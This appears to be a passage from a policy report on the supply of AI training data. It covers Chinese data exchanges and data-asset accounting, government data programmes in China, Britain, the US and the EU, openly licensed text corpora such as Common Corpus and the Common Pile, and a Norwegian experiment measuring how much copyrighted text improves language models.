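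According to the National Data Administration's *National Data Work Conference Calls for Accelerated Cultivation* (2026), officials now want to develop exchanges, companies that run data platforms, and other service businesses to circulate data. The argument for exchanges is plausible, but so far it rests on examples. A better test would be whether private buyers pay more for data that an exchange has reviewed, or find fewer faults in it.

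A Chinese company that wants to sell data abroad faces strict security rules, so a review by the exchange is useful. For the hedge fund's purchase, the seller made its own declaration, a law firm gave an opinion, and the Shenzhen exchange did a separate review. But by November 2022 the exchange's cross-border deals were worth only 11 million yuan in total, and the hedge fund's purchase made up nearly half of that. Foreign developers were evidently not buying much Chinese text there.

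### Data on balance sheets and in securities

Registering data can benefit a company financially even if nobody buys the data. Since January 2024, Chinese accounting rules have let companies record data as an asset, initially valued at what it cost to produce. Under American and international rules, a company generally treats the cost of creating its own data as an expense in the year it spends the money.

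Suppose a company spends 10 million yuan building a dataset. If it records the spending as an expense, that year's profit falls by 10 million. If it records the dataset as an asset and writes it off evenly over five years, profit falls by 2 million a year. The second method makes the first year's profit 8 million yuan higher and each of the next four years' profits 2 million lower. It also makes the company look less indebted, because its recorded assets are larger relative to its debts, although it has the same data and cash either way.

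The sums are still small. By December 2025, 136 companies on China's main stock markets had recorded data assets worth 3.8 billion yuan in their accounts, an average of about 28 million each. Another 417 unlisted companies had done so by March 2026, more than 300 of them owned by local governments. The Commission notes that the listed companies classed most of these assets as data to use or license, not as inventory to sell. The accounts are therefore weak evidence that much new data is coming onto the market.

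Companies can also borrow against data they have recorded as an asset. By mid-2024, the Shanghai exchange and its partner banks had arranged more than 100 million yuan of credit for ten companies based on their data, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *SDE officially launches data asset trading market* (2024). Investors have high hopes for data as a financial asset. Shares in the data company Xunce rose nearly 16% in a day in April 2026 after it announced a partnership with the Shenzhen exchange to turn data into marketable assets, according to Lee's *Xunce linked up with a state-run exchange*.

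Issuers have also sold securities backed by data. Buyers of such securities pay now for a claim on an asset's future income. Issuers sold 5 billion yuan of them in 2025, and the cumulative total reached 20 billion by May 2026. That is more than five times the value of the data assets on listed companies' books, although many of the issuers weren't listed. For most of these securities, the money to repay investors came from sources other than data. The first to rely entirely on income from data, worth 532 million yuan, was issued only in May 2026, and a state-owned financial company guaranteed it.

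In June 2026, regulators stopped approving new securities backed by data. Many issuers were companies that borrow on behalf of local governments, and they were using data to get around limits on local debt. People in the industry told the Chinese business publication Caixin that the data was unlikely to earn much. The halt removes one reason to register data that no developer wants. Registrations may grow more slowly, but they would then be a better guide to how much useful data is for sale.

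### Exchanges outside China

Open marketplaces for data have struggled elsewhere too. In 2016 the city of Copenhagen, the surrounding region and the Japanese company Hitachi opened the City Data Exchange, where public bodies and businesses could sell data about the city. It attracted few buyers and sellers and closed about two years later. Microsoft opened a general data marketplace in 2010 and shut it in 2017.

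Neither venture had a security agency entitled to demand its data, so distrust of the state can't fully explain the Chinese exchanges' difficulties. Buyers at any open venue have trouble judging data before they buy it. The newer marketplaces that charge AI crawlers partly avoid this problem because anyone can read a newspaper's site in a browser before paying to crawl it, which isn't possible with a factory's maintenance records.

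## Preparing government records for model training

Governments hold court judgments, safety inspections, hospital scans and weather readings, most of which they have never offered for sale. Some are now building public data reserves, records that the state holds or pays for and prepares for reuse. So far these reserves seem to contain plenty of data for specialist models and for chatbots to look up, but little new text for pretraining.

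How to prepare a record depends on what it is for. Court judgments can go into a pretraining corpus like any other careful prose. Labelled hospital scans can teach a specialist model to find tumours but contain almost no language. Crime figures change every few months, so it is better for a chatbot to look up the latest release than to rely on its training. Of these examples, only the judgments add to the stock of training text.

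### Listing the holdings

A government first has to find out what data it has. Britain's open data site, data.gov.uk, has linked to files published by public bodies since 2010. By the time officials began rebuilding it in early 2026, more than 30% of the links were broken. Councils and hospital trusts had merged and taken their websites down, hosting companies had closed, and some bodies had moved their data without updating the old links. Lanman and Panayotova (2026) report in *The National Data Library* that the team has removed 60,818 broken links and repaired others, which reduced the broken share to about 7%. The site therefore still lists more datasets than a developer can download.

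China's register of public data covers every province and had more than 130,000 entries by the end of 2025, according to *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (Gao, 2025). The National Data Administration's draft *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026) calls for an inventory of each industry's data and another of the datasets developers need. Without the second inventory, officials tend to publish whatever is easiest to release.

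### Clearing rights and privacy

A government that owns a file can't always license everything in it. A planning application may include an architect's drawings, and a public inquiry may reprint newspaper articles. Britain handles the simple cases with a standard licence, the Open Government Licence. The National Data Library, the new name for data.gov.uk, lets anyone republish its content under that licence or whichever other one applies.

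China's draft plan proposed to "appropriately expand the boundaries of fair use under copyright" for AI. Trivium China's *NDA's sectoral AI datasets plan gets less ambitious* (2026) reports that the final version was less ambitious and suggests that the authorities are struggling with intellectual property. Chinese developers therefore still can't be sure that they may train on other people's work contained in government files.

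Protecting privacy takes more work. The National Data Library launched with only non-personal, aggregated data, but even totals can reveal something about one person. Suppose a council reports that 48 children in a district have a speech delay, and a second table gives 47 for the same district without one small village. Subtracting shows that one child in the village has a speech delay, and the neighbours may know which. Statisticians deal with this by rounding small numbers or leaving them out.

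Free text is hard to anonymize, and the most useful prose in government files is often the riskiest to release. A social worker's note can identify a family by its circumstances even after every name is removed, and a model trained on the note might repeat those details.

However, officials' reluctance may hold back more data than the law does. Global Government Forum's *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project* (2026) describes interviews with 12 permanent secretaries, the most senior officials in British departments. Several said that legal limits were rarely the main obstacle to sharing data, and pointed instead to officials' sense of the risk and the lack of any clear reward for taking it.

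### Converting and describing the files

The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, built a small working version of the National Data Library, called NDL-Lite, to find out how hard the job would be. NDL-Lite combined more than 100,000 files from six public-sector sources into 38 gigabytes of standardised data. The institute's *Prototyping an AI-ready National Data Library* says the team had limited resources and used mostly open-source tools.

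The poor state of the files was a bigger problem than the software. In *Why AI agents are ignoring government data*, Simperl lists vague titles, missing descriptions and inconsistent formats, even for dates. The date 03/04/2026 could mean 3 April in one file and 4 March in another. A program that misreads it gives no error message and assigns the figures to the wrong month.

Legal text needs a different kind of conversion because Parliament amends many laws repeatedly. Each passage needs a record of when it took effect and what replaced it. Without those dates, a model trained on every version could give confident advice based on a repealed rule. One of the library's pilot projects is exploring how to prepare the National Archives' legal data for AI systems that advise small businesses.

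A good description states who made a dataset, what each column means, when the figures were collected and what they leave out. Simperl recommends writing it in Croissant, a standard format that software can read. Clear titles and a consistent layout also help a lot. They made datasets from the Office for National Statistics easy to find and use, even though the datasets came without attached descriptions.

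### Testing the data on a model

The Open Data Institute tested its prototype with AI agents, which can search for data and write code to analyse it. One agent combined official figures on electric car charging points with transcripts of parliamentary debates and produced a short report on rural business opportunities in under a minute.

The agents had trouble with crime data. The search mostly returned releases from individual local authorities, which the agents couldn't combine into a national picture. An important Home Office dataset on data.gov.uk hadn't been updated since 2018, and the newer version wasn't available through the statistics office's API. When official data was like this, agents ignored it and took statistics from less reliable websites.

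These tests show whether a model can look data up. Finding out whether the data is worth training on requires a comparison with other training data. Suppose a model answers 62% of legal questions correctly before training on a collection of tribunal decisions and 71% afterwards, while a copy trained on the same number of tokens from ordinary legal websites scores 69%. The decisions themselves then account for two of the nine points gained. With only 100 questions, luck can easily move a score by five points, so the developer would need several thousand questions to be confident of a two-point difference.

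Chinese officials have drafted a plan to combine inspection of the data with feedback from models that use it. They want a single evaluation that the whole country would accept. A shared evaluation could spare buyers from repeating checks on accuracy, completeness and consistency, but it can't establish how useful the data is to a given developer, because that depends on what data the developer already has.

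### Setting the terms of access

Most datasets listed by the National Data Library are open to anyone immediately, while a few need a licence from the publisher. In October 2026 a member of Parliament asked how many datasets the library had made available to accredited researchers and to commercial developers, and how long approval typically took. The government's reply, in UK Parliament's *Research: Databases* (2026), gave neither a breakdown nor a waiting time, because nobody tracks dealings between publishers and users. Open access is convenient for developers, but without records the government cannot tell whether any of them use the data.

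Sensitive records need tighter terms. Researchers who want to train models on Genomics England's library of genomes work inside its secure computing environment. Britain's planned Health Data Research Service would extend secure access to regional and national health records, with up to £600 million from the government and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity. The UK government's *National Data Library: progress update* (2026) says the service will start work by December 2026 and be fully running by December 2030. Someone still has to check the models that leave the secure system, because a model can memorise details of the patients whose records it was trained on.

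Governments in China often let a company process public records and sell products made from them, an arrangement called authorised operation. For example, a city might let one company turn its hospitals' records into anonymised training sets. The company can pay for cleaning that the city's budget wouldn't cover, but if it has no rivals, it can also overcharge for records that taxpayers have already paid for. *国家数据标准体系建设指南*, the national guide to data standards, plans common standards for authorised operation by the end of 2026, and also plans for outside bodies to assess how well the companies perform.

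A new state company may become an important operator. The government opened China National Data Group on 20 October 2026 to develop data resources and support AI, according to China Daily's *New data group to boost digital economy, AI* (2026). Its funders include the three big telecoms companies and the two main electricity grid companies, which hold records of most of the country's phone and power use. It is unclear from the announcement whether the group will get access to any of those records.

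### China's plan for industry datasets

The National Data Administration issued the final plan on 3 June 2026. It covers 19 sectors, including farming, manufacturing, healthcare, education and public security. It also covers five newer fields: low-altitude aviation, robots, self-driving vehicles, ocean technology and biological manufacturing. The April draft listed 18 sectors, and the final plan added social credit, a set of systems that collect official records on whether companies and people meet their legal and financial obligations.

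The plan builds on earlier work. In 2025 the agency and 26 ministries chose 72 lead organisations and assigned 140 dataset-building tasks, Gao reports. Seven cities have pilot data-labelling programmes that employ about 140,000 people.

By the end of 2028, national officials want "a range of" datasets tested in real applications, along with model projects, strong data companies, skilled staff and common standards, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions* (2026). These aims are easy to meet because none has a number attached. The province of Guizhou has set targets that outsiders can check. Guizhou Radio and Television's *七大行动推进行业高质量数据集建设，贵州明确41项重点任务* (2026) reports that the province wants at least 30 key datasets in 2026, 60 by 2027 and 100 by 2028, covering 25 local industries, including the distilling of baijiu, a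 strong grain liquor.

Officially, a high-quality dataset is a processed collection that developers can use directly to train a model and that improves the model's performance. Clean data that doesn't improve performance would therefore not qualify. Technical standards from August 2025 set five criteria for datasets: large scale, robust security, "correct" viewpoint, good results and wide application. Hoffman notes that the compliance rules bar content that violates "socialist core values", is discriminatory or infringes other people's rights.

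A separate national standard applies similar limits to the data used to pretrain generative models. CSET's translation of the draft, *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, explains that the draft's concept of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. China finalised the standard in April 2025. Political limits don't affect gearbox vibration readings, but they remove material from history, law and news, and a model trained only on what is left will have gaps in its knowledge.

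The standards also sort datasets into three grades. General knowledge comes from encyclopedias and internet platforms, industry general knowledge from papers, reports and official documents, and industry professional knowledge from organisations' internal systems. Developers already have much of the material in the first two grades. The third would help most, since it could fill gaps in coverage, but officials rate it as highly sensitive, which makes it the hardest to share.

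Users are supposed to find these datasets through a national platform, which opened for trial on 29 April 2026. Suppliers publish and evaluate datasets on it, users search for them, and officials monitor progress. The data stays with its holders, an arrangement officials call "physically distributed but logically centralized". The plan also encourages owners to list their datasets on exchanges.

### Why petabytes are not tokens

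China's official totals have grown quickly. The table's first row comes from Hoffman, the second from Gao, the third from Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026), and the last from ITHome's *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集超 12.6 万个，总体量超 1815PB* (2026). A petabyte is a million gigabytes.

| Date | Datasets | Total size | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 35,000 | 400 petabytes | 11 terabytes |
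| December 2025 | 100,000 | 890 petabytes | 9 terabytes |
| June 2026 | 120,000 | 1,565 petabytes | 13 terabytes |
| August 2026 | 126,000 | 1,815 petabytes | 14 terabytes |

It is tempting to read this as an enormous new supply of text. At 4 bytes per token:

1,815 × 10^15 bytes ÷ 4 ≈ 454,000 trillion tokens

That is about 1,500 times the estimated effective stock of public text (300 trillion tokens) and nearly 150 times the estimate for the whole web, including private messages. China can't have that much text, so most of the total must be other kinds of data, duplicates, or both.

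Video could easily account for the 1,815 petabytes. An hour of high-definition video takes up about 2 gigabytes, while a transcript of an hour's speech has about 12,000 tokens and takes up 48 kilobytes. If all the data were video of people talking, it would run to about 900 million hours, and the transcripts would contain only 11 trillion tokens. Some of the data may also be artificial, because official guidance recommends generating artificial data where real records are scarce or too sensitive.

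Requests from developers and officials fit this explanation. The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's list of wanted datasets leans towards video for training robots. In Xinhua's *National Data Administration: Advancing Embodied Intelligence Through Robust Data Engineering* (2026), the administration's director describes high-quality datasets as a foundation for robots that perceive, decide and act.

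Xinhua reports that the June total is 547 times the size of the National Library of China's digital holdings, which implies that the library holds about 2.9 petabytes. That much plain text would fill more than five billion books, so the holdings must be mostly page images, recordings and similar files. The comparison is of storage size and doesn't show how much there is to read in either.

The total could still include a useful amount of text. If 0.01% of it were plain text, that would be about 45 trillion tokens, close to the largest training set any developer has disclosed, and 1% would exceed the estimate for the whole web. A figure in petabytes is therefore almost useless for judging the supply of text. A count of tokens after removing duplicates would show how much there is.

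The number of datasets also needs careful interpretation. *工业高质量数据集研究报告* (2025), from the state-run China Academy of Industrial Internet, says that high-quality industrial datasets are poorly defined and the grading standards are incomplete. *人工智能高质量数据集建设指南* (2025), a guide from another state institute and Tsinghua University, adds that many organisations don't know which datasets they need or how to judge them. The national total works out at about 4,000 datasets per province, yet Guizhou is aiming for 100 key ones by 2028, so officials are clearly applying a much looser standard to the national count.

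By August the national platform had published just over 1,700 datasets, about 1.3% of the total built. That share could rise quickly because the platform was only four months old, and owners may also share data in other ways. For now, the number published is a better guide than the number built to what an outside developer can find on the platform.

### Britain's National Data Library

The National Data Library launched in June 2026 with a budget of more than £100 million, about twice what Google reportedly pays Reddit in a year. It is mainly a better catalogue, and the files stay with the bodies that publish them, much as they do in China. By October the government had added more than 80 pages of selected data on common topics to a directory of over 46,000 datasets.

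Five pilot projects announced in January are meant to show what better-connected data can do. They cover help with energy bills, support for people with long-term illnesses, planning for social care, legal guidance for businesses, and weather and climate data. A sixth, announced at the launch, will explore connecting health, education and childcare records so that young children who need help get it sooner. Leeds, the London borough of Hammersmith and Fulham, and councils around Liverpool are taking part.

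The legal pilot is the only one that clearly involves text for language models, and even there a system that looks up current law may be safer than one that relies on what it learned in training. The Met Office project offers specialist data and computing power. The others connect records to improve public services, which may be a good use of public money but does not relieve a shortage of training data.

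The quantity of text is small too. NDL-Lite's 38 gigabytes would come to 9.5 billion tokens if they were all plain text, but much of the data is tables. If each of the 46,000 listed datasets had ten files of the prototype's average size, together they would have at most 44 billion tokens, or 0.04% of the roughly 100 trillion usable tokens on the indexed web. Crawlers must already have collected much of this text.

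An older British project, the National Underground Asset Register, suggests that data can be valuable even when no model is trained on it. The register gives utilities and builders secure access to maps of buried pipes and cables belonging to over 600 owners. The government credits it with more than £400 million of economic growth a year, several times the National Data Library's whole budget. The figure is the government's own estimate, but the register can plausibly save money by preventing accidents such as a digger hitting a gas main.

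Responsibility for the library has also moved from the science department, which planned and launched it, to the Government Chief Data Officer in the culture department. The UK government's *National Data Library Expert Advisory Group* (2026) records that the outside experts who advised on the library's design finished in September 2026, a year after the group began.

### American and European programmes

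The American programme is aimed at researchers. The National Science Foundation (NSF) has chosen ten datasets for the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and students access to data and computing power. The NSF picked them through a competition run with 12 other federal agencies, partly for their value in teaching AI skills. One contains images for finding shipwrecks, another contains simulations of turbulent flow, and others hold microscope images of cells and data for mapping terrain.

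Only two of the ten look like obvious material for a language model. The Industry Documents Library is an archive of companies' internal papers, and PatchDB collects security fixes to software. Both could fill gaps in a corpus, particularly PatchDB, since it pairs flawed code with its repair. The other eight are specialist data, and their selection doesn't show that they have improved a model.

NSF also launched a programme to build and run national data systems, because it had no dedicated funding for them. The programme will pay for new systems, the expansion of successful regional ones and planning. These systems should make scientific data easier to find and reuse, but again they will mainly benefit scientists.

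The European Union relies more on legal duties. A 2023 regulation requires public bodies to publish certain "high-value" datasets for free in a machine-readable format. The datasets cover maps, the environment, weather, statistics, company registers and transport, so most are more useful for looking up facts than for pretraining.

Health records come under a separate law, the European Health Data Space, which entered into force in March 2025. Researchers and companies will have to apply for a permit to use the records for purposes that include training AI. They must work inside a secure system and may not use the records for advertising or to set insurance terms. Most of these rules don't apply until March 2029, so developers have gained little from them yet.

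### Deals with particular developers

Some governments also supply data to a chosen group of companies. Since September 2024, England's Department for Education has run a Content Store of lesson plans, assessment materials and learning objectives for companies that make educational software. This is well-organised text, but a national curriculum is too small to matter for pretraining. It can help a developer fine-tune or test a tutoring system, or give the system a reliable source to look things up in.

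In an August 2026 defence deal, the British government gained access to Ukraine's collection of battlefield recordings, in which cameras and sensors have captured millions of objects such as tanks and drones. The Open Data Institute's *Don't stop the music?* reports that three British start-ups, Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral, are running pilot projects that use buried fibre-optic cables as sensors to detect "protesters and hostile actors" at defence sites. Prisons, railways and energy plants may follow.

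The table compares what these programmes offer. "Delivered" means what they have made available or begun, because few have published evidence of better models.

| Programme | Main kind of data | Who gets it | Delivered by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's industry datasets | Specialist | Depends on the owner | Over 1,700 on the national platform |
| National Data Library | For looking up | Anyone | 80 topic pages and a directory |
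| Content Store | Curriculum text | Educational software companies | In use since 2024 |
| National AI Research Resource | Specialist | Researchers and students | Ten datasets chosen |
| European Health Data Space | Specialist | Permit holders | Law in force, access mostly from 2029 |
| Ukraine's battlefield data | Specialist | British government and partners | Pilot projects |

### Surveillance and a fair return

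Connecting records makes them more useful because it reveals more about people. Britain's energy project would combine data on earnings, benefits and energy use to find households that need help with their bills. The same data could also be used to flag a family for a fraud investigation. The government promises strict safeguards and says detailed data about young children will go only to the services that need it. A connected database will outlast the project that justified it, so such promises are easier to trust when the law limits what later governments may do with the data.

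Hoffman's concern about China is more serious. She argues that the June plan will make the police, city management systems and social credit more effective by combining data that separate agencies now hold. The late addition of social credit to the list of sectors supports her reading. The draft prohibits the illegal collection or use of sensitive data and calls for guarding against discrimination, but this ban does little to restrain a police force that has a legal right to the data.

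The British pilots with fibre-optic cables show that an elected government can also move quickly from one purpose to another. Detecting a saboteur at a military base is a reasonable aim, but detecting protesters is a different matter, and footsteps alone can't be used to tell why someone is there. Using such a system at railways and power plants needs its own justification, separate from the value of the battlefield data.

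It is harder to decide what the public should get in return. Simperl argues that the data must be usable and equally available to all, or British start-ups and universities will lose out to large American and Chinese companies. But those companies can also download free data, and they have far more computing power to use it.

Charging for ordinary text wouldn't raise much. At $10 for a book of 130,000 tokens, the price in recent licence offers, the 44 billion tokens estimated above would bring in about $3 million from each buyer. Collecting the fee would add paperwork for everyone and discourage the smallest users most. Free release seems the better policy for non-personal text, and the public benefits through better tools.

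Health records are worth far more than other government records, can do more harm if misused, and can't be replaced by crawling the web. A government can reasonably charge companies for access to them, or ask for a discount on whatever the companies build. Patients may be more willing to agree if they can see who used their records and what resulted, which requires the kind of log that the National Data Library doesn't keep.

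## Using library collections and openly licensed text

Anyone may train a model on text that has no copyright, or whose owner has already given everyone permission to reuse it. The largest public collections of such text together hold 2 to 3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of what Alibaba used for Qwen3. That is too little to relieve a shortage at the biggest developers, but it lets a university or a small country train a useful model with much less legal risk and publish what went into it.

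Text is in the public domain if its copyright has expired or never existed. Books published in the United States generally enter it after 95 years, and documents written by federal employees are in it from the start. Openly licensed text still has a copyright owner, who allows anyone to use, change and share it for any purpose. Wikipedia and most open-source software are openly licensed.

### The main collections

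The largest collection comes from Pleias, the company that expanded Wikipedia articles into synthetic text. It holds just under 2 trillion tokens, according to *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025). Old books and newspapers supply 886 billion of them. Government, legal and financial documents supply another 407 billion, about half from the US patent office. Code and scientific papers add about 280 billion each.

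*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) contains 8 terabytes of mostly English text from 30 sources, including research papers, code, patents, court decisions and transcribed videos. Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) released nearly a million scanned volumes from Harvard's library as *Institutional Books 1.0*. Some newer collections concentrate on one language, such as *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which has 3.1 billion words of Polish printed before 1918.

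| Collection | Tokens | Main languages |
|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus | 2.0 trillion | English (48%), French, German |
| Common Pile | About 1 trillion | English |
| Institutional Books | 242 billion | English (44%), German, French |
| Wieszcz-XIX | Roughly 7 billion | Polish |

The figure for the Common Pile is from Langlais and colleagues. At 4 bytes per token, 8 terabytes would be about 2 trillion tokens, so they may have counted only the text left after filtering. The Polish figure assumes the same number of tokens per word as the Polish text in Common Corpus.

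Adding up the figures in the table would count some text twice, because Common Corpus and the Common Pile both include US patents, court decisions, open-source code and books from the Library of Congress.

Langlais and colleagues say that their corpus is large enough only for small models. Such models are now commonly trained on about 1,000 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the corpus is large enough for a model with 2 billion parameters, though the rule of 20 tokens per parameter would allow 100 billion. Training on the corpus four times would help a model about as much as training once on 7.5 trillion new tokens.

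Scanning more books won't soon provide as much text as Qwen3's training data. Harvard's volumes average about 246,000 tokens each, so it would take about 146 million of them to match Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens.

Much of this text is not already in web corpora. Langlais and colleagues compared their collection with the 1,000 largest sites in FineWeb, a widely used collection of filtered web pages, and found that less than 2% of pages overlapped. But less of the text would be new to companies that have bought and scanned millions of printed books.

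### From a library shelf to a corpus

Not all the text in a library's collection ends up in a dataset, and Harvard's books are a well-documented case. Google began scanning them in 2006 and lists 1,075,899 volumes. Cargnelutti and colleagues could retrieve 1,004,977, and suspect that at least some of the rest were never scanned.

They then looked up each volume in a rights database run by HathiTrust, a digital library. Only 16,902 were known to be under copyright. Removing these, along with volumes of unclear status and a few with no text, reduced the collection from about 248 billion tokens to 242 billion. A library with more recent books would lose far more at this step.

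Google had already converted the page images to text with optical character recognition (OCR) software. Google's quality score for the text averaged 88 out of 100 across the collection, and a second tool gave nearly the same average. Ordinary prose converts well, but tables, graphs and sheet music often come out as fragments.

In *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*, Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026) cleaned the resulting text without reading the scans again. They removed pages that Google had scanned twice, set aside title pages and indexes, and deleted page numbers and the titles printed at the top of each page. They also rejoined words split at the end of a line, using a small statistical model to decide whether to drop the hyphen, as in "informa-tion", or keep it, as in "mother-in-law".

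| Step | Removed, set aside or marked | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 70,922 volumes | 6.6% of volumes |
| Copyright check and empty volumes | 6 billion tokens | 2.5% of tokens |
| Pages scanned twice | 2 million pages | 0.5% of pages |
| Title pages, indexes and similar (set aside) | 13.7 million pages | 3.6% of pages |
| Page numbers, headers and footers | 706 million lines | Not given |
| Repeated paragraphs (marked but kept) | 73 million paragraphs | 5.2% of paragraphs |

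The cleaned version has 217 billion tokens, 10% fewer than before, but only 3% fewer characters, so roughly two thirds of the drop in tokens isn't lost text. The cleaning removed 2.3 billion hyphens, which had inflated the count because a word broken in two takes more tokens than a whole one. The choice of tokenizer affects the count even more. Five tokenizers gave totals between 248 and 311 billion tokens for the full collection.

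Automatic cleaning makes some odd mistakes. In one book consisting largely of multiplication tables, the software misidentified an average of 8.7 numbers per page as page numbers and deleted them. The largest group of repeated paragraphs consisted of about 21,000 copies of a notice about library fines.

Lowry-Duda and colleagues mark most of the doubtful material instead of deleting it, because users want different things. They also supply a stricter version that drops repeated paragraphs. Within each book, it also drops the 10% of paragraphs that are most predictable to a small language model and the 10% that are least predictable. If the dropped paragraphs are of average length, about 165 billion tokens remain. A developer who wants only English would then have around 80 billion, a third of the published total.

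### Checking the licence of newer text

A Victorian novel is old enough to be out of copyright, but someone has to check the licence of a recent web page. Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 web crawls for pages that mention a suitable Creative Commons licence, a standard form of permission. They then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept only 537. On many sites, the licence covers only part of a page, such as a photograph, and not the article itself.

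Some people repost others' work under licences they have no right to grant, a practice Kandpal and colleagues call licence laundering. To avoid this on YouTube, Kandpal and colleagues picked about 2,000 channels by hand. They also rejected OpenAlex, a catalogue of scientific papers, because its licence information was unreliable.

Langlais and colleagues built most of Common Corpus's science collection from OpenAlex. A developer who shares Kandpal and colleagues' doubts about OpenAlex might leave out up to 281 billion tokens, or 14% of the corpus.

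The two groups also differ over model-written text. Kandpal and colleagues avoid it because it's still legally unclear whether anyone can openly license the output of a model trained on copyrighted text. Pleias repairs bad scans with a model based on Meta's Llama 3, which amounts to rewriting the text when pages are badly damaged.

*GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a collection centred on Dutch. Its rule is stricter because it excludes text under "share-alike" licences, which require anyone who adapts a work to release the result on the same terms. If a model counts as an adaptation of its training text, its developer would have to release the model on those terms too. The rule excludes Wikipedia, which both of the larger collections use.

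### How well models trained on open text perform

The best test of openly licensed text is Comma, a pair of 7-billion-parameter models that Kandpal and colleagues trained on a filtered version of the Common Pile. The model trained on 1 trillion tokens beat models of the same size and training budget, including the original Llama, on more than half of the benchmarks. It did especially well on exam questions and programming, and worse on everyday common sense. The model trained on 2 trillion tokens was competitive with Llama 2, even though its developers repeated the same data mixture, using some sources up to 16 times.

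These comparisons are fair on compute, but they favor the openly licensed text because the rival models date from 2023 and early 2024, and developers have since become better at filtering the web. In a smaller experiment that gives a more current comparison, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. The model trained on their text scored higher on every test than those trained on three other openly licensed collections, including Common Corpus. The model trained on FineWeb scored higher than theirs on most tests, but not on the two that cover school science and exam knowledge.

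The gap in common-sense scores probably reflects what people publish under open licences. Scores on HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses how a passage continues, depend heavily on whether the model was trained on blogs, tutorials, and writing about hobbies and sport. The Common Pile contains little of this material and many patents.

Langlais and colleagues trained two smaller models and describe them as comparable to others of their size. Their model with 1.2 billion parameters nearly matched Google's Gemma 3 1B on a multilingual grammar test, scoring 79.7% against 79.9%, but did worse on two tests of everyday reasoning. It scored 52.6% and 54.1% on those, while Gemma scored about 59% on both and guessing would give 50%.

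Several newer models use old text to imitate the language and knowledge of a past period. Lowry-Duda and colleagues list two that rely on Harvard's books. TypewriterLM has 7.2 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913, while talkie-1930 has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. Talkie-1930's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is about a tenth of the median for recent models of its size. Such models are useful to historians but don't show what a modern assistant trained on open text could do.

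"Open data" can also have a much looser meaning: data that anyone can download and inspect. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose training mixture is about 99% publicly obtainable. Most of that comes from NVIDIA's public datasets, which draw heavily on ordinary web pages, and the people who wrote those pages still own the copyright.

### The Norwegian experiment

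*The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports how much the work of Norwegian authors and publishers contributes to language models. Norway's culture ministry asked the National Library to measure this after publishers complained in late 2023 about the use of their work, so that the government could consider paying authors and publishers. The library had already digitised nearly all books in Norwegian and about 85% of the country's newspapers.

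The researchers built two corpora. The base corpus had 40 billion words from the web, public documents, code and works out of copyright. The extended corpus had 82 billion words, including 26 billion from books and newspapers that publishers control. Most of the other extra text was in foreign languages, which the researchers added to keep the same balance between languages.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on each corpus, and two more starting from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English. They used the same number of tokens for all four, about 256 billion. They also trained the base model further on nine selections of the copyrighted text, to compare books with newspapers and fiction with non-fiction. Finally, they fine-tuned the four main models on about 5,000 instructions and tested all 17 resulting models on 28 tasks in Norwegian.

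| Training text added to the base corpus | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Full extended corpus | +6.7% |
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | +6.5% |
| Newspapers | +6.4% |
| Books originally in Norwegian, and newspapers | +5.5% |
| Non-fiction books | +3.2% |
| Fiction | −1.4% |

Among the models trained from scratch, the one trained with copyrighted text ranked higher than the one without it in all nine areas tested. Repeated training data explains little of this difference. Training took about three passes over the base corpus and two over the extended one, but by the effective-data formula, three passes are worth only about 4% less than the same amount of fresh text.

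The results for separate kinds of text are less certain. The models trained on each selection had 10,000 more training steps than the base model they are compared with, so the extra training alone might account for part of the gains. Performance fell with fiction, which suggests that extra steps don't guarantee an improvement. But the fiction selection was also smaller than the newspaper selection, so the model repeated it more often.

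Fiction did make the model's writing more varied, and few of the tasks test storytelling. De la Rosa and colleagues call for better tests of creative writing and understanding of plots. Until such tests exist, the result is weak grounds for not paying novelists.

Copyrighted text made very little difference to the models that started from Mistral. These models had already learned from a great deal of other text, so additional text may have helped them less. Mistral's training data, which the company hasn't disclosed, may also have included similar material. Fine-tuning on instructions also narrowed the gap between the models trained from scratch.

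### What this means for small languages

Open collections can't supply enough Norwegian text. Common Corpus has about 0.66 billion Norwegian words, while the publishers' books and newspapers have 26 billion, about 40 times as many. Common Corpus also has more Latin than Italian, and less Chinese than Latvian. Its mix of languages depends much more on which libraries scanned their collections and which governments publish freely than on how many people speak each language.

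A small country that wants to license text should probably begin with newspapers. They produced nearly the whole gain in the experiment, and adding non-fiction books raised it by only 0.15 percentage points. Books could also be expensive. The 492,281 books in the experiment would cost about $5 million at the $10 a book in recent licence offers, but about $2.5 billion at HarperCollins's price of $5,000 a book.

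Starting from an existing model may help more than licensing publishers' text. In most areas, the model that started from Mistral and was trained without publishers' text ranked above the one trained from scratch with it. Starting from an existing model therefore looks like the better choice for a country that mainly wants a capable model, although the evidence comes from one experiment in a language fairly close to English. But the country then can't say what its model was trained on, so this approach doesn't suit a country that wants a clear legal position.

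### Old language, narrow subjects and prejudice

At least 60% of the volumes in Harvard's scanned collection date from 1820 to 1920. A model can learn English grammar and anatomy from a medical textbook published in 1900, but the book predates antibiotics and may recommend mercury as a treatment. The collection also covers subjects unevenly, with literature making up 24% of it, law 13%, and technology less than 2%.

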